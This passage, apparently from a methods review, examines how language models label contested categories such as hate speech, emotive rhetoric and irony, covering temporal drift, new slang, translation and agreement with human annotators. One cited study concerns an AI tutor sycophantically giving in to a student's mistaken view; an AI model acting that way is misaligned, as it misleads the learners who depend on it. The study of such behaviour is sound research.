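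A change in the sample explains much of the decline. One model, FLAN-T5-small, never labelled a post hateful, so its score depends only on the share of posts that were not hateful. Its scores imply that about half the posts were hateful in 2017 but only about 29% in 2022. F1 for a category falls when the category becomes rarer, even if the model recognises it equally well. The published scores imply that GPT-4o found about 80% of the hateful posts in both years, while the share of other posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 30% to 36%. If its error rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, its F1 for hateful posts would still have fallen to about 0.64. The 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only 120 posts, so small differences between years mean little.

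The second test used 341 pairs of sentences. In each pair, a new word or a new use of an old word replaced an ordinary one without changing the meaning. The new terms dated from 2020 to 2023 and included "doomscrolling", "long covid" and "ice" for petrol and diesel vehicles. A model that understands them should give both sentences the same label, so the team measured how often the label changed:

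label flip rate = pairs with two different labels ÷ all pairs

Six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so on 9.4%. Perspective API changed its label on only 2.9% and had the highest macro-F1, 0.71. A low flip rate alone doesn't show that a model classifies well, because a model that gives every sentence the same label never flips. The test also had no control in which an ordinary synonym replaced the original word, so some of the flips may not be due to the word being new.

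### Do the rankings really disagree?

The best-known result of *Hatevolution* concerns model rankings. Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared the rankings from their two tests with those from four static hate speech benchmarks, whose texts carry no dates. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For n models without ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks:

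correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Seven of the eight published correlations are negative, and all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks do not reliably indicate how well models handle changing language.

However, the scores in the same paper give a very different result. On the yearly test and HateCheck, for example, the squared rank differences of the 20 models add up to 396, so the correlation is 1 − 2,376 ÷ 7,980, or 0.70, while the published figure is −0.27. The table compares the published correlations with those calculated from the published macro-F1 scores.

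| Static benchmark | Yearly test, published | Yearly test, from the scores | New-word test, published | New-word test, from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | 0.70 | −0.07 | 0.66 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.68 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

The published correlations therefore probably contain a calculation error. Models that did well on the static benchmarks usually did well on the time-sensitive tests too. Scores on the static benchmarks correlate even more closely with one another, at 0.78 to 0.95, so the time-sensitive tests may still measure something slightly different. Several very weak models raise all these correlations because they rank near the bottom on every test. The order of the stronger models changes from test to test. GPT-4o ranks first on the yearly test but 11th on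 the Implicit Hate Corpus, and one fine-tuned classifier ranks first on HateCheck but ninth on the yearly test.

The scores in *Hatevolution* only weakly support the claim that conventional tests miss certain failures. The paper also used old models, and nobody seems to have repeated the two tests on the models of 2026.

### Why classifiers lose accuracy on other periods

A fine-tuned classifier learns whatever features separate the categories in its training texts. Some of these, such as an openly insulting phrase, remain useful over time, but others, such as the name of a politician or a current scandal, are useful only for a while. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of image and text models, found that the features that most improve accuracy within the training period are also the first to stop being useful. Testing on other texts from the same period cannot reveal the problem, because the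 temporary features still work there.

A classifier can perform much worse on text written years before its training data. *ParsHate* (2026) tested an existing Persian hate speech classifier on posts from 2013 to 2022. Its macro-F1 was above 88 on posts from 2020 to 2022, close to the period of its training data, but between the mid-50s and mid-60s on posts from 2013 to 2015. Classifiers trained on posts from all the years had steadier scores.

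Zero-shot models avoid one cause of this problem, since they do not learn their categories from a single labelled dataset. But they still learn language from text that people wrote in the past. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small language models on web text from one year at a time and tested them on every other year. To allow for some years being harder to predict than others, they subtracted the error of a model trained on the test year itself:

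excess error = error of the model trained on another year − error of the model trained on the test year

The excess grew with the distance between the two years. It was larger when a model trained on older text predicted newer text, as happens when anyone uses a finished model on new posts, than the other way round.

Scores for large current models also vary with the date of the texts. Thomas and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna answered questions about later news articles better than questions about earlier ones. On a task about which papers a scientific article cites, the models did worse on more recent articles. The news dataset ends in 2020, before the models' training ended, so recent training data does not make accuracy equal across periods. Neither task involves a contested category, though, and the trends could reflect gaps in factual knowledge or differences in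 difficulty.

Thomas and colleagues also tested 19 open models on 12 datasets to see how well past scores predict the next year's. Predicting from the most recent year's score alone gave about a third less error than averaging all earlier years. A social scientist who studies 20 years of speeches therefore needs gold labels from across the whole period. If a model's accuracy changes over time, an apparent rise in populism could come from the model's errors rather than from the speeches.

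### Hateful words with an innocent past

Many hateful words keep an ordinary meaning. "Snowflake" still means frozen water, "ratchet" a mechanism and "curry" a dish. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) published a lexicon of 19 such words. They searched 21,263 entries from existing lists of offensive language for words with both a harmless and a derogatory sense, then checked for the words in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. "Snowflake" appears 10,836 times in the newspapers and 1,923 times in the posts.

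Franzese and colleagues warn that language models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive. To reduce this bias, they had a model judge dictionary definitions without seeing the word itself. They then asked two Gemini 3 models to judge the remaining 522 words twice, once as an early 20th-century linguist and once as a present-day linguist. A word became a candidate if the model called it hateful in only one role.

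Franzese and colleagues ran each model ten times. Lists from two runs of the same model overlapped by only about 20% on average, and lists from the two different models by about 5%. The researchers kept the 23 words that both models had selected at least once, then removed four by hand. Given the low overlap, asking a model once whether a word was offensive in 1910 may not give a reliable answer.

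All 19 words in the lexicon moved from harmless to hateful, partly because it draws on newspapers, whose editors kept most insults out of print. It is therefore little help in studying slurs that people have reclaimed. Franzese and colleagues have not yet used it to test classifiers. Such a test could measure how often a model flags an old weather report that mentions snowflakes, and how often it misses "snowflake" used as a modern insult.

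*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's labels with the researchers' own on paragraphs from 17th-century English books. The model's average accuracy on six basic emotions was 0.94, but its overall F1 was 0.69, and its F1 for irony was 0.60. As with the protest example earlier, accuracy can look high when most texts do not belong to the category. Models also often disagree with the gold labels for emotion in modern tweets, so these F1 scores do not show that the age of the language caused the errors.

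A second exercise in the same study comes closer to isolating the effect of old language. A strong emotion classifier became steadily less accurate as language models rewrote texts in increasingly archaic English. Real historical sources are probably harder to classify than these imitations. Scans of old newspapers also often contain errors unrelated to changes in meaning. *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* (2026), which tested sentiment labels on scanned Slovene newspapers, recommends comparing several models for such work.

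### The same text in another language

Chatelain and colleagues cite Perspective API's treatment of German. The tool gives each text a score from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) ran it on about 1.2 million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and on English machine translations of them. The median score was 0.132 for the German originals and 0.012 for the translations. A moderator using the recommended threshold of 0.7 would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English.

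A translation program may soften insults, which could explain part of such a gap. But scores for Italian tweets hardly changed after translation, and random German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher than English ones. Nogara and colleagues also found that a few exact scores accounted for more than 10% of all the results for tweets from German-speaking countries. No particular words or characters explained this, so a technical fault seems more likely than a misunderstanding of German culture. This is a good reason not to compare toxicity between countries with an untested tool. Researchers will soon be unable to repeat the test, because Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

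In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) tested five general-purpose models on Urdu posts. Each model labelled a post as hateful, offensive or normal, translated it into English, then labelled the translation. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its label least often, for 15.9% of posts, and Qwen 2.5 7B most often, for 31.6%. The models labelled between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts normal in Urdu but harmful in English.

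Kara-Isitt and colleagues interpret these changes as uneven safety across languages, but their own check makes that uncertain. They translated 125 of the posts into English with two separate systems and had three of the models label both translations. Depending on the model, the labels for the two translations differed on 13.6% to 23.2% of the posts. The labels for the Urdu originals differed from those for the translations about as often, on 12.0% to 24.8%. Much of the instability may therefore come from wording or translation errors rather than any special difficulty with Urdu. The comparison also doesn't show which labels are correct.

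Gold labels can show whether translation helps or harms classification. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) used benchmarks with gold labels and found that translating texts before checking them for toxicity worked better in 13 of 16 languages. Translation seems to help more often than it harms, but researchers still have to check whether it preserves the distinction they are studying.

### Missing knowledge or poor interpretation?

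A model may misread a new insult because it has never seen the word, or because it knows the word but cannot tell how the writer is using it. Newer training data or a web search could solve the first problem but not necessarily the second. To tell the two problems apart, researchers can give the model the missing information and see how many errors remain.

*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 1,785 Korean words that entered the news from 2020 on. One is a blend of "hotel" and the French "vacances", for a holiday spent at a local hotel. Nine models wrote a dictionary definition of each word, and a Gemini model scored it out of ten against an expert's definition. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 7.49 when given only the word and 8.69 when also given a sentence using it. Scores were lower for more recent words, but less so when the models had example sentences,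 which suggests they could use the context to work out much of what they did not know.

GPT-5.4 still had trouble with finer distinctions. It chose the right new word to fill a gap in a sentence only 66% of the time, and models' wrong answers were mostly words with related meanings. Most of the models are newer than most of the words, so an early training cutoff is not the only explanation. New words are also rare, so a model may have seen too few examples to learn them well. The benchmark leaves out existing words with new meanings, so it would not include a Korean equivalent of "gammon".

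In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included this harder kind of change. They compiled 974 Chinese expressions that look harmless but have a harmful use, such as "Android" for people the speaker considers low-class. They fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-7B to look up suspicious terms on the web before labelling a sentence, and trained another without search. The table shows how many toxic sentences each system detected, depending on whether the original Qwen model already knew the term.

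| System | Terms Qwen2.5-7B knew | Terms it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuned, without search | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Fine-tuned, with search | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without search | 92.1% | 91.5% |

Search made little difference for known terms but added 9 percentage points for unknown ones, as one would expect if it supplies missing knowledge. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect, adding 33 points for unknown terms even without search. Part of that gain may come from learning to flag odd expressions without understanding them. For example, the version without search correctly flagged a phrase that literally means "ice deep underground", but explained it as mocking someone's emotional coldness. The phrase actually sounds like the Chinese for "mentally ill".

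Gemini 3 Flash did almost as well without search, which suggests that newer and larger models have already learned many of these terms. But the sentences may be easier than real posts. Cui and colleagues took them from lexicon entries that another model, Qwen3-Max, generated to illustrate the harmful meaning, though people reviewed the entries.

Hints can also help models use knowledge they already have. According to *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, Mendelsohn and colleagues tested a model in 2023 on dogwhistles, political expressions with a hidden meaning for insiders. The model explained more of them correctly when the prompt defined what a dogwhistle is. The definition did not reveal what any particular expression meant, so the model must have already learned some meanings that it failed to apply without the definition.

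Missing knowledge explains a large share of the errors on new words, and search or a few examples can often supply it. But a model can find the right meaning and still misinterpret the sentence. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, the fine-tuned model recognised that "little fairy" can be a derogatory term for women, but labelled the sentence safe because of the playful words around it.

Another of their examples fits neither explanation. The model correctly interpreted "calcium tablets" as gay films but labelled the sentence safe. Cui and colleagues counted this as an error because distributing such films is illegal under the rules they applied. An annotator in a country without such a law could understand the sentence and also label it safe. The researcher has to decide whose standards apply. A historian faces the same choice with a newspaper from 1900 that uses "retarded" as a medical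 term, and the codebook has to state whether "offensive" means offensive to readers then or now.

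## When a model and a human disagree, which is wrong?

In a speech to the United Nations, a delegate from the Maldives warned that environmental damage was threatening "the very survival of our people". Nakamura and colleagues included the speech in their task on climate securitization, the presentation of climate change as a security threat. Under their codebook, a text counts if it describes climate change in terms of security, conflict or instability. The codebook lists threats to a country's existence only as a borderline case, with no instruction on how to label them, and the annotators disagreed about the speech.

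Suppose the gold label for this speech is "yes" and a model answers "no". Either the model or the person who assigned the gold label may have misread the speech or misapplied the codebook. The speech and the codebook may also allow both answers, in which case neither is wrong. The model loses the same credit in every case, so a score against gold labels cannot show which explanation is right. For example, an excellent model scored against poor gold labels could get the same macro-F1 of 0.70 as an error-prone model scored against perfect ones.

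### Rereading the disputed texts

The simplest way to find out is to reread the texts. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) did this for 46 texts on which o3-mini, GPT-4o or both had disagreed with the gold label. The annotators were wrong in 10 of o3-mini's 35 supposed errors and 13 of GPT-4o's 31. Most of the others were real model errors. This kind of review favors the model, because nobody rereads the texts on which the model and the gold label agree, and some of those labels may be wrong too.

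People who label thousands of texts inevitably overlook things. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on identifying facts about speakers from their words, the human annotators missed that an Italian speaker who complained "This doesn't look vegetarian!" was probably a vegetarian, but a model inferred it.

Human labels can be a particularly poor standard when the task is to mark the exact words that contain an error or a propaganda technique. A manual review in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) judged 49.5% of the models' annotations correct, and 45.3% of a smaller sample of human ones. The models' correct annotations shared 24% of their characters with the human annotations, so a strict comparison would have counted many of those correct annotations as wrong.

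Other disagreements come from unclear instructions. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations with a chatbot, each rated for safety by 123 people. They fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels to infer what that person treated as unsafe. Some annotators had mistakenly marked conversations unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others had marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The gold label for such replies was "safe", but the instructions did not make clear whether changing the subject was acceptable, so these annotators had a reasonable case. Oesterling and colleagues add that clearer instructions do not always resolve the disagreement, because whoever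 rewrites them has to choose between competing views of what is harmful.

Sometimes rereading the text cannot settle whether the model or the human is wrong. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) asked people to label whole sentences for evaluative language. The labels were hard to assess because they did not show which words an annotator had reacted to, and the guidelines did not specify whether implied judgements counted.

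Benchmarks of contested social-science categories are not the only ones with faulty gold labels. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found enough errors and ambiguous sentences in two formal-logic benchmarks to make models' scores on them unreliable.

Rereading can also show that the model is wrong. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties. Crowd workers had to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. An expert relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' labels and agreed with the majority label on 88.3%, so the majority is a reasonable standard. By that standard, 21.7% of the comments in the test set were hostile. Qwen3.5 labelled 30.6% of a larger set of 25,974 comments hostile, and it applied the label too often to comments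 about border control or economic competition. If ambiguous comments were the only problem, its errors should have been split more evenly between false positives and false negatives, so Qwen3.5 seems to have applied a lower threshold for hostility than the crowd workers did.

The wording of the task also affects how readily a model labels a comment hostile. GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of the larger set hostile when Hakimi and colleagues asked a single question, but 21.8% when they asked first whether the comment was about immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. With the two questions, its balance of false alarms and missed cases was about the same as the human annotators'.

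### Fourteen studies and thirteen models

Nakamura and colleagues compared how often models agree with people to how often people agree with one another. They did not assume anyone's labels were correct, because a person who rereads a text to settle a disagreement can also be wrong.

The three authors, who are doctoral students at Harvard, chose 14 published studies that classify political texts. Thirteen came from three leading political science journals, and the other was the study of climate securitization. They picked one concept from each study and drew 100 texts at random. The authors and 13 models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), then used the same codebooks to label each text by whether it expressed the concept. The authors did not discuss difficult cases, because that would have given them shared rules that the models lacked.

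The table shows how well the students agreed with one another.

| Concept | Krippendorff's alpha | Pairs of labels that match |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 98.7% |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 93.3% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88.0% |
| Finance | 0.64 | 86.0% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 84.7% |
| Climate security | 0.43 | 87.3% |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 72.0% |
| Western dysfunction | 0.39 | 88.7% |
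| Fund allocation | 0.38 | 85.3% |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90.0% |
| Art of rulership | 0.36 | 75.3% |
| Adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64.0% |
| Enforcement of smoking bans | 0.22 | 70.0% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53.3% |

On the seven tasks with an alpha above 0.4, the students' agreement averaged 0.61. Agreement with the students ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 for all the models except Mistral 7B, the oldest. On the other seven tasks, the students' agreement averaged 0.28, and the same 12 models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

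Some alphas, such as the one for commercial issues, are low because the category is rare. The alpha for emotive rhetoric is low because the students split on 70 of the 100 texts. In one disputed text, a British politician praises a colleague's "distinguished record" of campaigning for her local hospital, which could be emotive language or ordinary parliamentary courtesy. Comparing a model's labels with the students' cannot show whether the model recognises emotive rhetoric.

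On the harder tasks, the 12 models agreed with the students slightly more than the students agreed with each other. An annotator who usually gives the group's most common answer will agree with its members more than they agree with one another, so this does not show that the models read better than the students. The German expert also agreed with individual crowd workers more than the workers agreed with each other, averaging 0.65 compared with 0.47 on a measure corrected for chance.

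The grouping of the tasks also favours the models on the harder ones. Nakamura and colleagues sorted the tasks by how well the students agreed on these same 100 texts, so some tasks may have ended up in the harder group partly because the sample happened to include many texts the students disagreed on. That would lower the students' average for the group, but not necessarily the models'.

The team also recruited 165 people in the United States through an online platform. Each labelled 20 texts from one study using the same codebook. These crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did on both the easier and the harder tasks.

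A separate project, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), also found that a model agreed with an expert about as well as two experts agreed with each other. It used Llama 3.3 70B to code what happens to a chatbot's claim after a user disputes it. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.52 between the model and an expert, and 0.54 between two experts.

### Do people and models find the same texts difficult?

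A model and a human could have similar averages even if the model misread texts that people find easy and made up for it on others. To check this, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one student at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed on it. On clear texts, the models matched the remaining student about 89% of the time on the easier tasks and 81% on the harder ones. When the other two students disagreed, the figures fell to 66% and 65%.

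The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided the students. If p is the share of the 13 models that answer "yes" to a text, then:

disagreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

This measure is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On texts where the students were unanimous, it averaged 0.075 for the easier tasks and 0.085 for the harder ones. On texts where the students disagreed, it averaged 0.250 for the easier tasks and 0.239 for the harder ones. A vote of 11 models to 2 gives 0.26, so even when the students disagreed, the models were on average far from evenly split.

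Experts had trouble with the same texts. Five political scientists labelled texts from the studies of climate securitization and fiscal policy. On the ten texts per study that divided the models least, the experts agreed with each other 93% of the time. On the ten that divided the models most, they agreed 60% of the time, and chance alone would give 50%. Specialist knowledge evidently did not resolve these cases, though 20 difficult texts are a small sample.

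A text can be hard to classify without being ambiguous, just as a hard sum has one right answer that people and models can both get wrong. Clarifying the classification rules gives better evidence of ambiguity, because it should reduce disagreement if the old rules allowed several answers.

Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for the task about an adversary's domestic politics, in which annotators had to separate political from military content. They added clearer definitions, more explicit rules on what to include, and guidance for passages that mix the two. Agreement among the students rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for small, older models.

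Much of the earlier disagreement therefore came from the codebook. The improvement might be smaller on new texts, because the students had already labelled these 100 once and had written the new rules themselves. A new codebook can also raise agreement by moving away from the original concept, but there is no sign of that here, since under the new rules the students disagreed with the original study's labels about as often as with one another.

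### How strong is the case for equivalence?

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent", meaning that models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, and that both have trouble with the same texts. In their view, label quality gives researchers little reason to prefer careful human annotators to models.

The students had no training in the tasks, though, and never discussed difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. The difference can be large, as it was with the codebook for political credit-claiming. A model that matches untrained people may still fall well short of a trained team.

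The students were also testing their own hypothesis. For three of the studies, they could compare their labels with those of the original annotators, and they disagreed with the annotators no more than with each other. This makes it unlikely that they labelled the texts in an unusual way.

The wording of the codebooks may also suit language models, because GPT-5.5, one of the models in the comparison, helped to write them. All 14 tasks had yes-or-no answers, which are easier to choose between than dozens of categories. Three further tasks, with detailed codebooks from other researchers, help to answer both concerns. Nakamura and colleagues added them because their own codebooks might have lost distinctions that the original studies made. One was a yes-or-no task on nostalgic language, another had three categories, and the third, BFRS, the dataset of political violence in Pakistan, had 12.

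| Task | Agreement among the original annotators | GPT-5.5 with the original annotators | Another strong model with the original annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nostalgic language, 2 categories | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Political texts, 3 categories | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.44 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| BFRS, 12 categories | Not available | 0.64 | 0.67 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

These results support the main finding for strong models, but not for all the weaker ones. On BFRS, the two models agreed with the original labels much more than the students did, at 0.46. The dataset has been public for more than a decade, so the models may have seen its labels in training, which could explain part of their lead.

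The samples are too small to rule out moderate differences. With 100 texts and a rare category, changing a single label can shift alpha considerably. On the easier tasks, the models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, so some were well below the students' 0.61. Finding no clear difference between two groups is weaker evidence that they are about equally good than a positive result from a test designed to show it.

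The most serious objection is that people and models may share a bias. In a yes-or-no task, two annotators who both get a text wrong always give the same label, so their shared mistake counts as agreement. If three students from one university and 13 models all mistook ordinary parliamentary courtesy for emotive rhetoric, alpha would be high even though the measurement was wrong.

Models share many mistakes with each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and that more accurate models do so more. Neither study tested the labelling of political texts or showed that models share their mistakes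 with people. But the results mean that agreement among 13 models is much weaker evidence than agreement among 13 independent judges.

Together, these findings suggest that when a strong model disagrees with one untrained annotator on a task like these, the disagreement alone is weak evidence that the model is wrong. This does not imply that the model is as good as a trained team, or that labels on which everyone agrees are valid.

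### When can a model replace an annotator?

A researcher cannot tell from an average over 14 studies whether a particular model is good enough for a particular task. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test for deciding this.

The AltRA-Test needs texts that at least three people have labelled. In each round, a program draws a random sample of these texts with three human labels each and calculates alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and calculates alpha again. The program repeats this with hundreds of random samples. The model passes if, in about 95% of the rounds, alpha rises or falls by less than a set margin:

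margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among the people)

If alpha among the people is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so alpha has to stay above 0.56 after the swap. The margin is wider when people agree less, because requiring near-perfect consistency would make no sense for a subjective task.

With the wider margin, useless annotators can also pass. Suppose one of three labels is replaced with a random one, drawn in the right category proportions. Two of the three pairs then match only by chance, so alpha falls to about a third of its former value. If the human annotators' alpha was 0.60, it drops by 0.40, ten times the margin. If it was 0.10, it drops by only about 0.07, which is less than the margin of 0.09. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random annotator never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but began to pass below that level. They recommend using the test only when human agreement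 is at least 0.2.

The same problem affects any comparison with human agreement, including the one in the 14-task replication. Matching the level of human agreement means little when people hardly agree at all. By the 0.2 standard, the labels for emotive rhetoric are unusable, and those for the enforcement of smoking bans are barely usable.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They passed in 95, or 47%, with the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

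Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. All 11 text models passed on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews, and none passed on the datasets about persuasion and loneliness. On loneliness, alpha among the human annotators was 0.90, but it fell to 0.61 when the best model replaced one of them. Since two of the three pairs of annotators then included the model, its agreement with the humans must have been only about 0.47. On persuasion, alpha fell from 0.31 to 0.06 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of the humans, which implies that the model agreed with them no better than chance.

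These failures are evidence against a general claim that models and people are equivalent. Ambiguity cannot explain the loneliness result, because the people agreed almost perfectly. They may have shared rules that the prompt left out, as probably happened with the empathy task, or the models may have misread the texts. The test cannot separate these explanations, but in both cases replacing a person with a model would have made the labels worse.

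One dataset, CIFAR-10H, allowed a check against known answers. People correctly identify the objects in its photographs 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test therefore seems to work well when each item has a right answer.

Testing whether a model agrees with human annotators tells researchers less when the categories are contested. Omar and colleagues point out that the test cannot detect errors the model shares with the annotators. A model can also pass by agreeing with most people while disagreeing with a smaller group. On the DICES dataset, four models passed when all the annotators were tested together. When each of 13 demographic groups was tested separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three models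 failed among Latinx annotators.

### Using disagreement between models

If models disagree mostly on difficult texts, researchers can use that disagreement to decide which texts people should check. This takes little work and requires no gold labels. Nakamura and colleagues recommend it for finding gaps in a codebook. They also propose reporting a range of results for texts that remain ambiguous, instead of forcing a label.

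A study of legal texts provides independent support. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three people with legal training read 220 opinions by US Supreme Court justices and answer 14 questions about each. One question was whether the opinion followed the text of a law or its purpose. Annotators could choose either or answer "hard to say", an option missing from the yes-or-no tasks in political science.

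All ten models answered "hard to say" more often when the three people split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three gave different answers. The same questions were also difficult for both models and people. The people agreed with each other least on whether an opinion favoured treating everyone identically or correcting existing disadvantages. They agreed 50.8% of the time on that question, and the models agreed with them 48.2% of the time.

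For seven of the ten models, the most common mismatch was a cautious one: answering "hard to say" when a person had chosen a side. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the most common was choosing the opposite side from the person.

Disagreement between models can also show where experts should spend their time. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked on a codebook with 30 labels for what tutors do in online lessons. Six models used an early version to label 6,595 remarks by tutors. On separate remarks that experts had labelled, the models' weighted F1 was 0.295 for the ten labels they had disagreed on most and 0.660 for the ten they had disagreed on least.

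Two experts then labelled 120 of the disputed remarks and explained their reasons, which took each of them about three hours. GPT-5.6 Sol used the explanations to rewrite the codebook, and accuracy on the separate remarks rose from 53.4% to 64.9%. Accuracy was 57.8% with a codebook the experts had revised themselves over six months. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the codebook without the experts' help, accuracy stayed at about 53%. The model could not infer what the experts had intended from the disagreements alone, which showed only where the rules were unclear.

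Both experts had already spent six months discussing the categories, so three hours of work did not really replace those months. Their explanations drew on that experience, and the labels used for scoring came from the same discussions. A team new to the subject might gain less.

A researcher needs several different models for this method. Nakamura and colleagues also ran each of seven open models ten times on the same texts, to see whether changes in one model's labels could serve as a warning. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 40.6% of the texts that divided the students and 11.2% of those that did not. Gemma 3 27B hardly changed its labels on either group, so its consistency did not show that a text was clear.

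Models also often give conflicting labels when the instructions are vague. Oesterling and colleagues asked five older models whether chatbot replies about drugs and weapons were safe. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the replies. The dataset had no detailed guidelines, so these conflicts may reflect the missing definition of "safe" as well as mistakes by the models.

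Models can disagree about a text even when it is not ambiguous. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two models judged whether an AI tutor had given in to a student's mistaken view. They disagreed on 530 replies. The researchers reread all of them and decided, after discussion, that the tutor had given in to the student in 520. If most of the replies had allowed both answers, the decisions would probably have been less one-sided, so it is more likely that one of the two models was usually wrong.

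The researchers also reread 100 replies on which the two models had agreed, and changed the label for ten. Anyone who checks only the texts on which models disagree will miss errors like these, so people also need to label a random sample of the texts on which the models agree.

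## Can models predict how people will disagree?

Nakamura and colleagues found that language models tend to disagree with one another on the texts that divide people, so a researcher can use several models to find contested texts. Predicting how people will split on those texts is harder. Chatelain and colleagues want to test whether models can weigh conflicting perspectives, and a model that cannot tell whether a post will divide readers 55 to 45 or 95 to 5 lacks a basic part of that ability. Comparing a model's answers with gold labels doesn't test whether it can predict the split, so researchers need other scores.

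### Scoring a prediction when no single answer is right

Suppose five people read a reply on social media. Anna, Ben and Carla call it ironic, and David and Emma do not. A model predicts that 90% of people would call it ironic. Its answer matches the gold label, "ironic", so it gets full credit on a conventional test. To compare the prediction with the soft label, researchers can use the Manhattan distance:

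distance = sum over labels of |share of people − predicted share|

For this reply, the distance is |0.6 − 0.9| + |0.4 − 0.1| = 0.6. The distance ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 2, when the model assigns zero probability to the only label people chose. A model that predicted 45% for the gold label would choose the wrong label, but its distance would be smaller, at 0.3. Some researchers count the gap for only one label, which halves these figures.

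Ratings on an ordered scale need a different measure. If everyone rates a reply 6 out of 6 for sarcasm, a prediction of 5 should count as a smaller error than a prediction of 1. The Wasserstein distance does this by multiplying each misplaced share of the ratings by the number of steps it would have to move.

A researcher may only want to know which texts will be divisive. If p is the share of people who say "ironic", the variance of their labels is:

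variance = p × (1 − p)

The variance is half of Nakamura and colleagues' measure of disagreement between models, so an even split gives 0.25. For the reply above, the variance is 0.24 among the people and 0.09 in the model's prediction. Researchers calculate both figures for many texts and correlate them. A high correlation means that the model predicts more disagreement for texts on which people disagree more, even if it underestimates the amount every time. But variance doesn't depend on which side is larger, so a model that predicted 40% for this reply would match the people's variance exactly and still get the majority wrong.

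In perspectivist tests, the model has to predict each person's own label, not just the share of people who chose each label. The score is the proportion of individual labels it gets wrong. Suppose a model predicts that Carla, David and Emma will call the reply ironic and that Anna and Ben will not. Its predicted share of 60% is exactly right, but it is wrong about four of the five people.

A perfect score is usually impossible when only a few people have labelled each text. If 60% of a large population would call the reply ironic, a random sample of five would contain exactly three such people only 35% of the time. A model that correctly predicted 60% would have an average distance of 0.33 from such samples.

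### Separating opinions from slips

The same person may also call a comment toxic today and acceptable next week, through carelessness or a passing mood. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed a correction for this in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same text repeatedly without remembering earlier answers. They want to judge models against these labels so that only real differences of opinion count.

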